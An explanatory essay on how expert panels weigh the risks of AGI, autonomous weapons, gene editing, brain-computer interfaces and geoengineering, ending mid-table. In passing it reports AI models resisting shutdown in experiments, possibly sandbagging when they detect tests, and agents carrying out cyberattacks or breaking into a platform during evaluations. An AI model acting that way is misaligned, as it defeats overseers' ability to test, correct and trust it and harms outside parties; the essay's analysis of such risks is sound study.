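# Weighing the risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence beside autonomous weapons, gene editing, brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering

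## The five technologies and what expert panels are asked to judge

Expert panels often have to judge a technology before it is fully developed. Governments, funders and research bodies bring specialists together and ask how much good and harm the technology might do, and how likely each outcome is. Such panels have considered artificial general intelligence, autonomous weapons, gene editing, brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering. Supporters of these technologies promise large benefits, while critics, including some of the supporters, fear widespread or irreversible harm. The risk researcher Seth Baum calls the choice of whether to proceed with such a technology a "great downside dilemma". The people making that choice often have no numbers except a panel's estimates.

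### The technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Narrow AI does one task or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Today's chatbots and agents are too versatile to count as narrow, and how close the best of them come to AGI depends on the definition. People hope AGI will do expert-level work, in medical research for instance, at a tiny fraction of its present cost. They most fear loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

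Panels differ on what counts as AGI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires at least the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, weights each at 10%, and tests for them with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced them, but the zero shows why the choice of definition matters. Someone who defined AGI by the jobs it can do might well apply the term to a system that can't store new memories, while Hendrycks and colleagues would not.

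*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes a table of rival definitions of AGI, with an objection to each. One definition comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said AGI should be able to do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. The objection is that this leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion, which is fair given the word "general". For an expert panel, though, it matters more that all members use the same definition than which one they use.

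An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement or some other signal, and it fires when the readings match a stored target profile. The definition does not require AI, so it includes landmines. It excludes software that only advises a commander and missiles that steer themselves to a target a person has already picked.

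The benefit is easiest to see in defence, where automatic guns on warships shoot down incoming missiles. The risk is that an autonomous weapon may hit civilians or escalate a conflict, because its user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will strike, or when. The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty, and its paper is advocacy as well as analysis, but it acknowledges that militaries today mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and with a human supervisor who can intervene.

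Gene editing changes DNA at chosen places in living cells, and its risk depends heavily on how far the change can spread. Somatic editing alters a patient's body cells, so the patient's children don't inherit the change. The main worry is an edit in the wrong place, which might cause cancer. UK and US regulators approved the first treatment that uses the editing tool CRISPR, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Heritable editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos. It could permanently free a family from a serious inherited disease, but it could also pass a mistake to descendants who never agreed to it. A gene drive is a genetic element built to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance. Researchers hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The fear is that it would spread beyond the target population and that nobody could reverse it.

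A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. It can let a paralysed person move a cursor or produce speech. It could also give a company or a state access to mental information that the user never meant to share.

Geoengineering is the deliberate use of technology to alter the Earth's climate, and it covers two different things. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by seeding the ocean with iron so that plankton grow and absorb it. It addresses the cause of warming, but slowly, and some methods could damage ecosystems. Solar geoengineering, which causes most of the dispute, cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often by putting particles into the stratosphere. It could bring temperatures down quickly, but it might also cause drought or thin the ozone layer. If a large programme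 stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return fast, which researchers call termination shock.

### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Risk, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. European lawmakers wrote nearly the same formula into the EU's AI Act, where it is the second entry on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Neither definition comes with a rule for combining the two. The usual rule is to multiply:

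expected loss = probability × severity

A hazard with a 1 in 2 chance each year of killing 2,000 people has the same expected death toll, 1,000 a year, as one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing 1 billion.

Managing them the same way would be a mistake. The smaller disaster will happen about every other year, so regulators can count the deaths, try a fix and see within a decade or two whether it helped. Insurers can price the risk, and courts can award compensation. The larger disaster will almost certainly not happen in the lifetime of anyone now alive, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the precautions work, and if it does happen, there may be little chance to do better next time. The estimate of its probability is also far less reliable. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is ten times the estimate, and observation won't reveal the error in time.

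The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to multiplication for this reason. They prefer to say that risk is probability "and" consequence. On their account a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answer is a list of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage. Sort the scenarios by damage, add up the probabilities from the worst one upwards, and the result is a curve that gives the chance of damage at least as large as any chosen amount. For the first hazard above, the curve stands at 1 in 2 as far as 2,000 deaths and then drops to zero. For the second it lies almost flat along the bottom, but it runs all the way out to a billion. The average hides that difference.

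Any such list is incomplete, and a critic can always say that the dangerous scenario is the one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the analyst should add an "other" category and give it a probability too. They also point out that the case for any alternative, including doing nothing, has the same gap. Their reply seems logically right, but it offers little reassurance about a new technology, where "other" may be the largest entry on the list.

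They also distinguish between two ideas that are often both called "probability". Frequency is what repeated trials show, while probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. The first hazard above soon produces a frequency, but the second can only be given a degree of belief, and few people have much feel for probabilities as small as one coupon in a million.

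Some governments already rate the likelihood and impact of a risk separately. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses a five-point scale for each, and rates a national power outage as unlikely and catastrophic. But the lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, so a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-1,000,000 risk look the same. Officials also plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and leave out highly unlikely extremes, which are much of what people fear from AGI. AI's evolving impact is not placed on the register's grid of likelihood and impact, because the UK government treats it as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method.

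### Four kinds of panel

When an event has never happened, its probability has to come from somebody's judgement. Assessors collect that judgement in four main ways.

- In a perception survey, many respondents rate or rank risks once, without discussion.
- In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own.
- In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities that the organisers can later score against events.
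- In a consensus committee, a small appointed group reviews the evidence and agrees on a written report.

A panel's answer can depend on what it is asked to judge and on who sits on it. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) compares two early attempts to find out what AI researchers thought of long-term dangers. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave an 8% probability to an outcome for humanity that was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". About 20 leading researchers had met in 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In their report, they expressed overall scepticism about any large-scale loss of control and recommended telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

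Beckstead and Ord had limited trust in both results. Only 29 of the 100 had answered the survey, and they were experts in building AI systems, not in forecasting how those systems will affect society. The 2009 group had invited no one to represent people who were worried about the danger, and it gave no reasons for its scepticism. The two results established only that informed people disagreed, so nobody could rule the danger out.

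Committees have since grown larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

### Why assessors group these technologies

Assessors group technologies as different as landmines and brain implants because the promised benefits are large, they could harm a great many people, and there is little experience to learn from.

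An early example of the grouping is *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a seven-author policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. The brief puts synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing (3D printing and its possible successors) and AGI in a single class. It argues that each could cause hundreds of millions of deaths or more, might be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials, and might arrive faster than politicians expect. There are no past frequencies for these dangers, and a catastrophe is too harmful to learn about by trial and error. The brief also argues that no single country or company has enough reason to pay for safety from a global disaster, because the benefits go to everyone, including people not yet born. It concludes that policymakers should address "the class of unprecedented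 risks as a whole".

They also put a price on it. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3%, which makes each later year count for a little less, all future output comes to more than $2,000 trillion in present value. They took a 10% chance of catastrophe over the century, or roughly 0.1% a year, and supposed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value:

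$2,000 trillion × 0.1 × 0.001 = $0.2 trillion

So protection against technological catastrophe would be worth at least $200 billion a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is no more reliable than the 10% chance it assumes. That figure came from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who put the chance above 10% and were presumably more worried than most people. If they had said 1%, the answer would have been $20 billion.

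The grouping is contestable. The second Oxford paper, the chapter by Beckstead and Ord, appeared the same year in a report by the UK government's chief scientific adviser. It covers engineered pathogens, AI and geoengineering but not distributed manufacturing. Neither paper lists autonomous weapons or BCIs, and both discuss engineering pathogens rather than editing patients' genes.

The five technologies also differ in maturity. Armies have used mines for generations and doctors have trial data on somatic editing, so "little experience to learn from" is false of some of them. They also differ in how far their harm could spread. A faulty brain implant injures the person who has it and a somatic edit affects only the patient, but a gene drive could cross borders, and particles in the stratosphere would affect everyone.

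Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raise another difference in a case study printed with the Beckstead and Ord chapter. Not using geoengineering is feasible and may even be the default. Short-term benefits and commercial pressure drive the development of some of the other technologies, so the practical task is to steer it. A panel can therefore ask about likelihood and severity for all five technologies, but whether to start is still an open question for solar geoengineering, as it no longer is for AI.

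## How assessing AGI differs from assessing the AI already in use

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. They had randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure whether AI screening saved lives, but a health service deciding whether to buy the software can still compare its benefits and harms.

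Nine months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a very different kind of assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

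This "low" is the conclusion of an argument rather than a measured frequency, because there had been no catastrophes to count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out that argument as eight claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive misalignment unnoticed by the company is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, but each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts at even odds and that each reason favours safety by 3 to 1. If the reasons are independent, the odds multiply to 3⁴, or 81 to 1, and the chance of hidden misalignment falls to about 1%. If all four rest on the same flawed tests, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the chance is 25%.

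An argument that relies on a model's limited capability also has to be made again for each stronger model, and at some point it will no longer hold.

Near misses are the closest thing to a count of catastrophes. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a group of hazards that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems. The company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests. Such incidents are good evidence that a rating was too low but poor evidence of how much too low, because nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

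### What changes between the two assessments

Evidence about AI already in use comes from trials, usage data and reports of accidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, found in its *Preliminary Report* that AI built for a single task already brings measurable gains. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The screening prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified.

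Evidence about chatbots and other general-purpose systems is more mixed. The panel reports that employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. No such data exist for AGI, so assessors have to rely on tests of weaker models, theory and expert judgement.

Harm from AI already in use can take time to appear. In a randomised trial of AI in mathematics lessons, involving nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than students without AI, but worse in a later assessment. The harm showed up only in that assessment, but a single trial was still long enough to detect it. By contrast, nobody knows when AGI will exist, and the harm people fear most from it might come years after that.

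The worst harms from AGI could be larger than those from AI already in use, and harder to correct. The UN panel links several severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal, to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes. Because these incidents happen separately, families, journalists and courts can investigate each one, and developers can change the product. A loss of control over AGI might happen only once, with no later chance to make such corrections.

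The effects of AGI might be permanent, whereas a hospital that finds its screening software unreliable can go back to using two radiologists. Some current AI is harder to undo. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards.

A small trial is informative when full use will look much like the trial, as when the next woman to attend a Swedish clinic will probably resemble the 106,000 who came before her. A new AI model may be quite different from the last one, and Anthropic's report acknowledges as a limitation that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Large numbers of AI agents may also interact in ways that no test of a single agent can reveal.

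Screening software can't detect that it is being tested, but a large language model sometimes can. The UN panel warns that a model which recognises a test might deliberately underperform and so hide a dangerous ability. Statisticians would call this bias rather than random error. Adding patients makes a drug trial more precise, but if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind won't correct the bias. Testing can also be dangerous in itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were undergoing an evaluation.

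Finally, AGI differs from AI already in use in who makes the decisions and who bears the risk. When a health service chooses whether to use AI in screening, the women who run the risk also stand to benefit. A few companies decide how quickly to build towards AGI, but everyone would bear the harm. Those companies also hold most of the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

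METR had much wider access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

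### Harms that can be sampled and harms that cannot

The table applies the same points to near-term AI and the five technologies. Gene editing needs three rows, because its forms differ so much.

| Technology | Main evidence | When the worst harm would appear | Worst case | Can people undo it? | Does a small trial predict full use? | Might it behave differently under test? | Who decides, and who bears the harm |
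|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term AI | Trials, usage data, incident reports | Days to years | Many separate harms, some fatal | Often, but not once weights are public | Often, for a single task | Yes, if general-purpose | Companies and institutions; users and the public |
| AGI | Tests of weaker models, argument, expert judgement | Unknown | Permanent loss of control | Perhaps not | Poorly | Yes | A few developers; everyone |
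| Autonomous weapons | Military tests and limited use | Minutes to months | Mass civilian deaths or a wider war | No | Partly, since enemies adapt | Not deliberately, but battle differs from a test range | Armed forces; often foreign civilians |
| Somatic editing | Clinical trials | Months to years | Death of the patient | Not for that patient | Yes | No | Patient, doctor and regulator; the patient |
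| Heritable editing | Laboratory and animal studies | A lifetime or more | Inherited disease | Not in people already born | Poorly | No | Parents and doctors; descendants |
| Gene drives | Caged populations and models | Years after release | Ecological damage across borders | Perhaps not | Poorly | No | The releasing country; its neighbours too |
| BCIs | Small patient trials | Months to years | Brain injury, or mass access to mental information | A surgeon can remove an implant; nobody can recall leaked data | For injury, yes | No | Patient, maker and regulator; the user |
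| Solar geoengineering | Climate models and volcanic eruptions | Years to decades | Severe drought or termination shock | Partly, but a sudden stop is dangerous | Poorly | No | One or a few states; everyone |

The first two rows both cover AI but don't look alike, so the real divide isn't between AI and everything else. Screening software has more in common with somatic editing than with AGI. AGI looks more like a gene drive or solar geoengineering, except for its possible response to being tested.

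A better distinction is whether assessors can estimate the harm from a sample of cases. To do that, they need many separate cases, similar enough that they can use some to predict the rest. The harm must also appear while the study is still running, and it must be possible to stop before the damage becomes intolerable.

Somatic editing is a good test of this idea because it sounds as if it belongs with the frightening technologies. It is new, it alters DNA and the change is permanent. Yet doctors treat one patient at a time and a bad edit stays in that patient's body, so each result tells them something about the risk to the next. There is even a simple formula for how much they learn. If n patients go through treatment and none suffers a particular harm, the highest true rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that record satisfies

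(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If none of the 50 patients in a gene-editing trial develops cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. If a harm doesn't appear among 53,000 people, roughly the number in each arm of the Swedish trial, its true rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000. A small gene-editing trial therefore rules out only common harms, and a two-year study of any size would miss a cancer that takes ten years to develop. But doctors know that more patients and longer follow-up would reduce the uncertainty.

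AGI can't be assessed from past cases because there are none, and a thousand safe but weaker models don't count as cases of a stronger one. The same problem affects heritable editing and gene drives, even though they may use the same molecular tools as somatic editing, which can be assessed from past cases.

Most of the other technologies also have some harms that are easy to measure and others that are not. Surgeons can count infections from brain implants, but no clinical trial will show whether a government would one day misuse the data. An army can measure on a test range how often an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target, but not whether two such weapons facing each other would start a war. Researchers can count a chatbot's false answers much more easily than they can measure its effect on public trust. An assessor would therefore do better to group harms by how well they can be measured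 than by which technology causes them.

The difference between assessing AGI and assessing current AI is not absolute. Engineers estimate the chance of a nuclear meltdown partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they can sample, and AI evaluators might similarly use the failure rates of safeguards. The method depends on knowing how small failures combine into a large one. Engineers understand this fairly well for reactors, but for AGI it is much of what experts disagree about.

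### Putting AI's present and unprecedented risks on one scale

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT-led team (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) tried to compare both sorts of harm directly. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to misaligned AI. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

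For every risk, each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how severe the harm might be by September 2030. The World Economic Forum, by contrast, asks its respondents about the current year, the next two years and the next ten. The experts' rubric covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, the environment, privacy and democratic norms. "Severe" harm could mean up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

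The experts answered under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
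|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Under pragmatic mitigations, five still did, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

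These are startling numbers for a five-year period, and the threshold explains a good part of them. A risk can qualify as catastrophic by any one of several routes, so the probability the experts gave was

P(catastrophic) = P(mass death or huge financial loss or some other extreme harm).

An expert who expected $100 billion of fraud but was certain that nobody would die could still give a high probability. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore an upper limit on the panel's probability of a million deaths from that source, and the published averages give no lower limit.

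The top level is also much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths. Treating $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000, whereas US regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. At their valuation, the equivalent loss would be about $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that in a single year. A risk that costs $10 billion a year would cost $50 billion over the study period, so an expert who added up the losses would only have to expect them to double for the risk to reach the top level.

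A stricter definition produces much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The highest of those is about a sixtieth of 21.5%. The two groups were answering different questions, so the gap isn't evidence that they disagree.

The 18 risks do not add up to a single probability of disaster, because they overlap heavily. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every catastrophe on the list came from the same few events, the chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined figure and warn readers not to infer one.

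They also concede that their panel may have been more worried than most. Its members were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and some had nominated themselves. The order of the top five risks deserves little weight, since their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. A more useful result is that the experts rated false information, a familiar problem, almost as severe as dangers that have never occurred. The rankings also depended on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when everyone chose the three risks that concerned them most.

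The study supports the contrast with mammography on who bears the harm. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for prevention. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that the same gap exists in aviation, where passengers run the risk and engineers must prevent it. Aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to close the gap, but AI has much less of this.

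### What committees do when the evidence is thin

Consensus committees have been more reluctant to offer numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave society unprotected. The report sets out the evidence and the disagreements but leaves policy choices to governments.

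The UN panel adopts the idea, citing the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs that report, also co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is not fully independent. The panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Its executive summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability.

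The panel lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much AI would help a terrorist cause a pandemic. The General Assembly restricted the panel to civilian matters, so its work leaves out military AI and can't help anyone assess autonomous weapons.

Much of the firmest evidence concerns what AI can do. With the help of advanced models, developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same ability could help attackers, but nobody can yet measure the harm that would follow. Experiments have also shown AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. These results show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen outside laboratory scenarios built to provoke it.

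Bengio said in a United Nations press release (2026) that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. This is true but weak, because it would hold whether the risk were one in ten or one in a million. Committees that avoid numbers avoid false precision, but they make it hard for a government to decide how much protection is worth paying for. The Delphi figures have serious faults, but critics can find them because the experts specified a threshold, a date and a percentage.

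The UN panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends harder and more realistic tests, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release, including incident databases. Monitoring should work well for harms that occur as many small incidents. It would help prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures of the same kind came first and somebody acted on them.

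### The dispute over present and speculative risks

Some researchers think speculative dangers already get too much attention. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 people who had published AI research and asked what one thing worried them most. Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. When the researchers chose from a list of harms, their top three matched those of the British public: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should stop speculating about the future and work on risks that already concern people. They also object to surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction, arguing that this treats the researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain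 they are.

The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry, which doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about losing a job next year. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It used about 50 categories and counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk. Together the four come to at most 10%, about level with malicious use, and possibly less because one answer could fall into several categories. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, earlier than the publication date suggests, and only 7.6% of those invited took part.

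Even taken at face value, the survey shows only what researchers worry about, while the objection depends on attention to one risk coming at the expense of another. That is plausible for ministers' time or newspaper space, but less so for specialist staff, since an expert on hospital software can't readily switch to testing whether a model deceives its evaluators.

The UN panel replies that by the time clear evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. This seems right for harms that can't be sampled, since requiring a track record of AGI catastrophes before taking precautions would mean waiting for at least one. But without some limit, the same argument would justify precautions against any invented disaster that would be too late to prevent once the evidence was clear. A speculative risk needs something more to warrant attention, such as a plausible mechanism that researchers have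 partly observed. Loss of control meets that standard because models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but meeting it does not make the outcome likely.

Some precautions don't require settling the dispute. With better access to AI models, independent evaluators could look for bias and privacy leaks as well as deception. A good incident database would record both a chatbot's harmful medical advice and an agent's attempt to escape a test.

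## Choosing a panel, questioning it and testing its answers

A usable question for a panel specifies an event, a threshold and a date, so that people who disagree about the answer would agree afterwards on who was right. "Could AI be catastrophic?" is a poor question because almost anyone can answer yes and mean something different by it.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), on threats to humanity. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000.

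The cause needs a definition too, since deaths from an AI-designed pathogen could count under AI or under biology. Sometimes nobody can establish the cause even afterwards. For laboratory leaks, the XPT's organisers therefore have a separate panel estimate the probability that each deadly outbreak came from a laboratory, and an estimate of 30% counts as 0.3 of a leak (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

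Members also need to know what to assume about policy. A forecaster who gives a low estimate of risk may think the technology is safe, or may think it is dangerous but expect governments to regulate it well. The XPT organisers left forecasters to guess what governments would do, which Williams counts as a limitation. The MIT-led Delphi study partly addressed this by asking every question under two policy scenarios.

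### Choosing the members

Specialists are the obvious people to ask, but few of them are neutral. A surgeon who implants electrodes knows far more about infection and scarring than outsiders do, but may also own shares in the company that makes the electrodes. Specialists can also be inclined to overestimate a risk. Many people who study human extinction chose the subject because they already thought extinction likely enough to be worth a career, so a high estimate from them partly reflects what they believed before they began.

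Generalists have less to gain from any particular answer. The best known are superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues picked out for their accuracy on questions such as who would win a foreign election. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the average forecaster in Tetlock's tournament rated the correct outcome more likely than not on 75% of days, while superforecasters almost always did. But superforecasters may know little about the technology, and their record covers forecasts at most a year or two ahead, on subjects with plenty of precedents.

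Some questions are too broad for any one kind of specialist. A climate modeller can estimate how fast temperatures would rise if a solar geoengineering programme stopped, but has no special expertise in whether a war would stop the programme. An assessor can divide such a question and put each part to people who know about it.

A panel's makeup depends on who accepts the invitation as well as who receives it. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. He suspected that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them. If he is right, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters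 in general, and the experts who took part were less worried than experts in general.

Recruitment pushed the experts in the opposite direction. The organisers advertised partly through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nobody can say which effect was larger. An assessor can at least publish such figures, record panel members' financial interests and report specialists' and generalists' answers separately.

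### Asking for numbers and reasons

Members should first answer alone, so that nobody copies a confident colleague, then exchange reasons and revise. An assessor needs the reasons to know what evidence should change an estimate. A sudden advance in AI should raise the risk estimate of someone who thought AGI was a century away, but not necessarily that of someone who expected it soon and thought it would be safe.

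People have the most trouble estimating very small probabilities. The Institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the reference list, several people picked the lowest number still on it. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind, so we can't conclude that the list had corrected an exaggeration. The Institute had not repeated the experiment on experts or superforecasters by the time Karger described it. Both groups are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but even a much smaller effect could change an estimate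 tenfold.

Reference points can also help. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American will die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. She could make the comparison because she knew something about both stings and lightning, but nobody has a comparable list of extinctions. A cautious assessor would put the question to different panel members in more than one format and publish the results side by side.

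### Where each kind of panel fails

A perception survey is cheap and can reach thousands of people. It works well for finding out what respondents worry about, but not why, because nobody asks them to defend their answers. A low response rate can make the sample unrepresentative, and small changes in wording can shift the results.

Members of a Delphi panel answer anonymously, which stops the most senior person from deciding the outcome. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and strongly recommended Delphi studies to companies building AGI. However, members whose answers are far from the median may move towards it out of fatigue or self-doubt, and the resulting agreement can then be mistaken for evidence.

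Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be accurate, since the organisers rank and pay them by results. This works well for questions whose answers will soon be known. The incentive is much weaker for a question about 2100, because few forecasters expect to be alive when their answers can be checked.

A consensus committee is the best of the four at reading evidence together and explaining how something might go wrong. But every member usually has to accept the same text, so it tends to omit claims that a minority disputes, and whoever appoints the committee can decide much of the outcome by choosing its members.

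### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The mean is the sum divided by five, and the median is the middle value. The geometric mean of odds takes more work. Convert each probability p to odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0178, so p = O/(1 + O) ≈ 1.7%.

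The table gives all three results, and shows what happens if one expert at either end takes a more extreme view.

| Method | Result | If the highest estimate were 80% | If the lowest were 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.3% | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
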